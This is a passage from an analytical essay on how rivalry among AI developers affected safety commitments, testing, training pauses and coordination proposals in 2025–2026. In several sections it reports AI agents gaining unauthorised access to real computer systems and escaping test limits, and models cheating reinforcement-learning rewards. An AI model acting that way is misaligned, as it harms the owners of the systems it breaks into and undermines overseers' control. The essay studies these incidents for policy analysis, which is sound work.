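The last condition keeps safeguards from falling indefinitely, because OpenAI can't lower its own below those of the rival it is responding to. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above that developer's. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

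The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose criminals could use a rival's unprotected model to do 90% of the harm they want to do. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would then prevent only the remaining 10%, and relaxing them would add little harm. But a second system that might escape human control adds substantial risk even if a rival has already built one. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be almost 10%. Anthropic's argument about rivals also mixes the two kinds of danger.

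OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence than Anthropic's rewrite that competition changes developers' safety commitments, because the clause is optional and conditional, and its use would be public. Still, two leading developers with different leaders and business models changed their safety rules within a year of each other to take account of rivals' behaviour, which a developer with no rivals would have had no reason to do.

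### Reports of shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge.

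OpenAI did not deny that testing had become faster, but told the newspaper that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder, the framework OpenAI published a few days later relies on both automated tests and in-depth reviews. Both accounts could be true, because a computer can repeat a thousand known tests overnight, while people may need weeks to think of a danger that nobody has written a test for.

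Comparing later models with GPT-4 can also overstate the decline in testing. GPT-4 was a large step up from earlier models, and OpenAI released it when the company had few close competitors. By 2025 companies were releasing smaller updates much more often, and a small update might reasonably need less testing than a new generation. A fair comparison would use models that differed about equally from their predecessors, but the anonymous accounts don't include one.

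Late safety reports are easier to verify than skipped tests. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and that the release was experimental. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that a company skipped any tests. But the public was using Gemini 2.5 Pro before outside researchers could read Google's findings, and a company can avoid a promised report by labeling the release differently.

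Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety. These insiders know the competitive pressures well, but their opinion does not measure how those pressures have affected safety work.

### Departures and unfulfilled budgets

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over the next four years. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that the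 company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

This case comes closest to a measured fall in safety investment, because OpenAI stated a budget and several people said the company didn't deliver it. These accounts show that teams inside OpenAI competed for chips, but not how much of that competition was due to pressure from rival companies and how much to the number of chips needed to serve ChatGPT's many users. A company with an equally popular product and no rivals might have made the same choice.

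A resignation also doesn't remove a researcher from the field. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, the same month. If safety researchers move to the companies that treat them best, competition for staff could reward careful employers, but it would also leave the less careful companies with fewer people to object.

People who leave may disagree with their former employers about why they left. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a television interview in which Dario Amodei insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this claim almost immediately. Soares also argues that a company that builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

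### What outside assessors found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. Anthropic produced the first one, in February 2026, because of a new duty to publish such reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research, and Anthropic planned changes in response.

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and claimed that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR assessed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree with it, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"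 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report, which Anthropic had shared with them in its internal version. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but removed nothing.

If weak capabilities keep the risk low, that protection disappears as the models improve. METR's conclusion is therefore more worrying in a fast race than in a slow one, though it contains no evidence that the race made Anthropic's methods worse.

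In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more nonpublic information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced on October 15, in which Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential facts, and it heavily redacted METR's November 5 assessment of research acceleration.

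The most direct recent case of rivalry limiting a safety practice is at Anthropic, which allowed more outside access than before but restricted what the public could learn because of concern about competitors. The company could reasonably reply that publishing the details would have made the race faster and so more dangerous. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its conclusions.

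The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares more companies. A panel of experts grades each developer on areas such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for plans to keep superintelligence under control. The grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind had risen slightly since July 2025, so the index showed no general decline over those months. But the index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer.

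In November 2026, shortly after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, and the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement shows how much trust Anthropic had lost among people who follow AI closely. But its standard is absolute, so someone could sign it while thinking that Anthropic was safer than its rivals or safer than it had been a year before.

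### Safety work that grew or cost something

Other evidence suggests that competition has not always weakened safety work. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before its release in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot competed closely with other open-weight developers but accepted the lower score to limit misuse.

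The sacrifice was fairly small. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about one-sixth of the improvement. Few ordinary customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, although security firms might. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the missing skills back into it. The case shows that a company in a close race can still accept a worse result for safety when this does little harm to its main business.

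OpenAI gives up more to run its monitoring, since the chips it uses could otherwise train models or serve customers. OpenAI introduced the monitoring at about the time it paused some of its training, and Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. Competition therefore does not always force companies to drop expensive precautions, since OpenAI added one that its main rival had not matched.

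Amodei made a broader version of this argument in an October 2026 reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including strict filters on biological information, support for a Californian safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He argued that these steps outweighed Calvin's list of failures, which included the February rewrite and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of models. He defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

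A list of Anthropic's sacrifices rebuts the claim that it never makes any, but it can't show that competition has no effect, because the company might have sacrificed more without rivals. Several of these steps also had other benefits. Filters, for example, protect the company from blame for an attack. Mowshowitz thinks that in some cases other considerations forced the company to act.

The number of people working full time on AI safety has also grown, from an estimated 400 or so in 2022 to about 1,100, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The total includes people at charities and universities, so it doesn't show how safety staffing changed inside the companies. The companies' capability research grew very quickly over the same years.

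Accidents can increase safety work regardless of competition. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's practices. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier reports. Its faster response after the incidents suggests that public embarrassment can make safety work a higher priority, though this helps only with dangers that give a warning first.

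### Other causes of the same changes

Developers have sometimes given reasons other than competition for loosening their safety rules. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The company had also missed one deadline by three days because it was improving its methods. Measured by the number of tests per year, this change would look like a decline in safety work, although the quality of each round may have improved.

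Developers also change their minds about which dangers are serious. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a terrorist was more likely to get help by tricking a public model into answering. The argument is reasonable, but a company learns which rules are inconvenient when it has to obey them, so a revision made then needs a better explanation than one made years in advance.

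Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate into one. By the time of the company's stock-market filing in October, it was twice the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress. The fastest rate can't be lower than the average, so the new threshold is at least as hard to reach as the old one. The change may have made the definition clearer or more sensible, but it also came while the company's models were approaching the threshold.

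Politics is another cause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* notes that the February rewrite came during a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic also benefited, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The episode shows how politics and competition can combine, since the state could punish one company for a restriction partly because another was ready to take its place. It doesn't show that the government wanted the rewrite, and Anthropic was resisting its demands at the time.

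Tegmark blames the companies for this. He told Axios that they had spent years obstructing regulation, and that the pressure might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the developers could have reduced the competitive pressure themselves, and each company's claim that it can't act alone is less of an excuse.

None of the cases clearly connects weaker safety work to a belief in controlling advanced AI. Anthropic's argument in February was about who would set the pace and who would be left to do safety research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes a commercial argument in its prospectus, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. A company could hold both views without expecting anyone to control the long-run future.

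### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would track the same measures at several developers over several years and look for changes after a rival's unexpected advance. Suppose one company loses its lead and cuts its testing from eight weeks to four, while another company whose position hasn't changed goes from eight weeks to six over the same period. Better tools probably explain about two of the four weeks the first company cut, and competition may explain the other two. Looking at the first company alone would make all four seem to be the result of competition.

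The comparison also needs a measure of how good the tests are. An outside evaluator could plant a known fault in a model and see whether the developer's normal process finds it. If a four-week process finds as many planted faults as an eight-week one did, the shorter schedule has not obviously weakened testing. Evaluators would need new faults each time, because developers would soon learn to look for repeated ones.

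Figures for computing power need to cover everything a company does, including serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that extra safety computing can come either from customers or from capability research. Imagine a company that uses 60 units for capability research, 4 for safety and 36 for customers, so that safety gets about 6% of its research computing. It then moves 6 units to safety:

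| Source of the extra 6 units | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14% |
| Capability research | 54 | 10 | 36 | 16% |

The published share would look almost the same in both cases, but the company would have put less into the race only in the second. The first option can still reduce risk. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A fall in safety's share could likewise come from more capability research or less safety research, so an observer needs all the amounts, not just the ratio.

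Someone also has to decide what counts as safety, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can both prevent accidents and sell more subscriptions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) addresses this problem by proposing that companies log every computing job, including its type, its user and the model involved. Auditors would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen warn that a basic version would be too easy to cheat if companies were under pressure to appear slower, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, the error would be larger than all the computing power Anthropic reported using for safety research in July.

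Records of past safety testing would help more than new promises. Companies know how long they tested each past model, who did the work, and whether a manager shortened it. Evaluators with access like METR's could compare the testing periods with the dates of rivals' releases and publish the pattern without revealing research secrets. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if the industry agrees to slow down, so records from before any agreement would also be a baseline for judging whether it had worked.

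## Cases of restraint and agreement between developers

Between April and December 2026, leading AI developers held back a model, stopped some of their own training, asked governments for a way to slow down, and signed an accord on safety. The pauses are the best evidence of what developers will give up in a race, because a company that stops training loses time to its rivals, whereas signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice.

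### Pauses in training

During the summer and autumn, AI agents at several companies got past the limits of their tests or training and reached the internet or other organisations' computers. In response, OpenAI paused some of its work twice, and Anthropic once.

| Company | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several weeks, after incidents it reported in July | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and their training in higher-risk environments |
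| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies blamed it for part of the trouble, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the August pause. The company concluded on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls, so the pledge may have helped bring about the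 pause. But OpenAI paused only some of its development, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that it was already rewriting the framework.

OpenAI wrote that securing its systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait for better-isolated systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a 20% overhead only to the computing it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for this overhead.

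The second pause was slightly shorter but covered more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as saying this pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

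If the pauses set OpenAI back, the effect is hard to see in its competitive position. It released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after judging that the model might be critically good at hacking. Axios reported that days later OpenAI announced that a stronger unreleased model had proved a result for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. On September 29, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI launched a range of products, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Three weeks after that pause ended, Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, though Anthropic took the lead in November. OpenAI might have stayed level or led without the pauses, but no public evidence shows this.

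Together, OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two exactly level teams take no precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic were close to level and both stopped some work for weeks. A company that expected a lead of a few weeks to decide the future would have found such a pause very hard to justify, unless it thought that continuing would probably end in disaster. The pauses suggest that neither company thought the race was that close to its end.

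### The pause that rivals could not see

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had already paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then. The first statement gave a misleading picture of what the company was doing, though it didn't strictly contradict the second, since the pause covered only the riskier training environments.

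In between, Heath (2026) suggested three reasons why Anthropic might not have paused: its alignment work could be ahead of OpenAI's, its models could be less capable, or it could be seeing warning signs it hadn't discussed. The third was closest to the truth. An experienced reporter couldn't tell whether Anthropic had slowed down, so OpenAI probably couldn't either. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can reciprocate a rival's restraint only if it can observe that restraint.

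Anthropic also gave up some product work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. According to Firstpost, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. The summer's pause shows that the company would still stop some training to fix a fault in its own systems, but not that it would stop because models in general had become too dangerous.

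Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the pauses in Nolan's article but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company that pauses by choice can resume whenever it likes, and its rivals learn little about what it will do next time.

### A model kept from general release

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). It kept the model from general release, which prevented criminals from simply buying access but also cost Anthropic sales, because most paying customers couldn't buy access either.

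However, Anthropic still had the model. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic claimed that an early version of Mythos achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a test of code optimisation, a skill useful in AI research. A company that hoped to win by automating research would also have reason to keep its best model to itself. Withholding a release is therefore ambiguous evidence of restraint, unlike pausing training, which clearly slows a developer down. Withholding a release also means that rivals wait longer to see what a company has built.

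Anthropic did not lose its position over the decision either. By September, Karpf (2026) described the company in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and an upcoming stock-market listing.

Some delays that year were involuntary. Nolan's July article reports that the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. The administration also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company loses less by holding back a release that the government may block anyway, so restraint after the spring of 2026 is weaker evidence of a developer's own caution than the April decision is.

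### Requests for someone else to set the pace

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The following week OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

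On July 28, employees of rival AI companies issued a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, though they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

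akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By a rough count that used LinkedIn for staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

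The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies feel pressure to go faster than they would like. It is weaker evidence of where that pressure comes from, because the text doesn't distinguish the fear of losing customers from the fear that a rival will become dominant. Two signatories from OpenAI described the pressure differently. Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

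In September Amodei proposed a more detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for a change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the summer's incidents suggested that a similar but more capable group of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
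- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argues that slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. He says a coordinated plan would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is Anthropic's condition for slowing down.

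### Whether asking costs anything

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the July statement by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him and also mentions the suspicion that leading developers want rules to keep out smaller rivals. Gizmodo made a similar complaint about Anthropic's call for coordinated pacing, arguing that companies can look like champions of safety without taking any real initiative.

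Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The plan would make all developers adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors. Evaluators would sit beside Anthropic staff who have the same skills and are paid much more, and may end up applying for jobs there.

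A company's private actions can also conflict with its requests for rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, which is a good answer to part of this criticism. If only one developer stopped, the race would continue among the rest, and in Gan's model restraint by a single laboratory achieves only a fraction of what a common rule would. Rivals who agreed to delay their products could also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges this problem, which is why Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism.

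But a developer that had no intention of slowing down could give the same reply, so the request alone doesn't show whether a developer is sincere. Its actions without a rule are better evidence. Anthropic has let METR's staff in, and METR has already severely criticised one of its risk reports, which suggests that Karpf's fear of capture has not yet come true. OpenAI's reported lobbying against audits is evidence against its sincerity, because an audit law would bind its rivals too.

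### The White House accord

On September 29 six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

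1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's analysis it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

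The accord's main achievement was to include people who had stayed out of earlier efforts. xAI had been absent from the July statement, and on the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Both companies could accept the accord because it required so little. A developer that already tested its models and reported to its board might only have to add an outside auditor.

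The signatories also disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws. In July, employees had asked the government to help build tools for slowing down development. Two months later, the government had their employers promise to supervise themselves. The accord could make a law easier to write by establishing practices that everyone already follows, or harder to pass by making it look unnecessary.

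### A proposal for limits on capability

The idea closest to an agreement on speed came from OpenAI in November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but the proposal postpones the hardest decisions, such as where to set the limits and who would enforce them.

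Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after the first stage of its training and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI tests this on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives the results as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%. The two losses differ by only 0.23, so an error of 0.02 in measuring a model would matter.

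Kaplan replied on behalf of Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it is easy to game, would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index that Anthropic uses and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained its advantage after the first stage of training. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures can't be compared between companies.

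A cap on loss would probably still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall. If leading closed models behave the same way, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would also put more effort into methods that the cap didn't cover.

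The type of limit also affects who benefits. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 90, and each gains 10 points a year, so the rival is a year behind. A rule that halves everyone's speed keeps the gap at 10 points but puts the rival two years behind. A rule that stops everyone at 110 lets the rival catch up a year after the leader gets there. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress when Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning. OpenAI proposed limits on the level of capability soon after Anthropic had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index. Each proposal suits the company that made it, so the two may find it hard to agree on one. This doesn't mean that either company chose its proposal for that reason.

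The information the two companies shared with each other is more encouraging. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that this was a real drawback. Twelve days later, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic was "responding in kind" by publishing its own loss curve. This is the clearest case of one leading developer responding to another's openness by being open itself. It also provides some of the information about rivals' progress that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to pace. But each company chose what to publish, and The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays propose no outside body to check the figures, while Kaplan's reply suggests evaluators who work inside the companies.

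### What moved the developers

Fear of accidents explains the pauses best. They followed specific failures, stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, and mostly ended once new controls were in place. Concern for reputation would explain OpenAI's public announcement, but it explains less well why Anthropic secretly paused for weeks while publicly denying that a pause was necessary. Some people inside the companies are also much more afraid than the pauses suggest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, yet he continued to work there. Even when people strongly fear catastrophe, many seem to ask for coordination rather than stop on their own.

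Reputation affects a company mainly through the people it wants to hire or keep. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using the same pressure by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could make developers compete on safety, but only on practices that recruits can see and care about.

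Investors could encourage or discourage restraint. Heath thought that the market might have reacted strongly to OpenAI's August pause if the company's shares had been publicly traded. In September Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay probably didn't leave it short of money.

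Regulation has so far done more to stop particular releases than to bring developers together. The administration held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the accord created no new requirements. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. A company that expects such a law has reason to adopt some of its rules early and try to influence the rest, so companies may be taking voluntary steps partly to prepare for regulation.

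The belief that someone will control the future through AI mostly limits cooperation. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan calls for coordinating with China while continuing export controls, which Beijing may see as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

Altman and Brockman write, in an essay quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anyone who really believed this would have much less reason to want superintelligence first, whoever their rivals were. OpenAI has not yet acted as though it fully believes this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum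 speed*, it aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.
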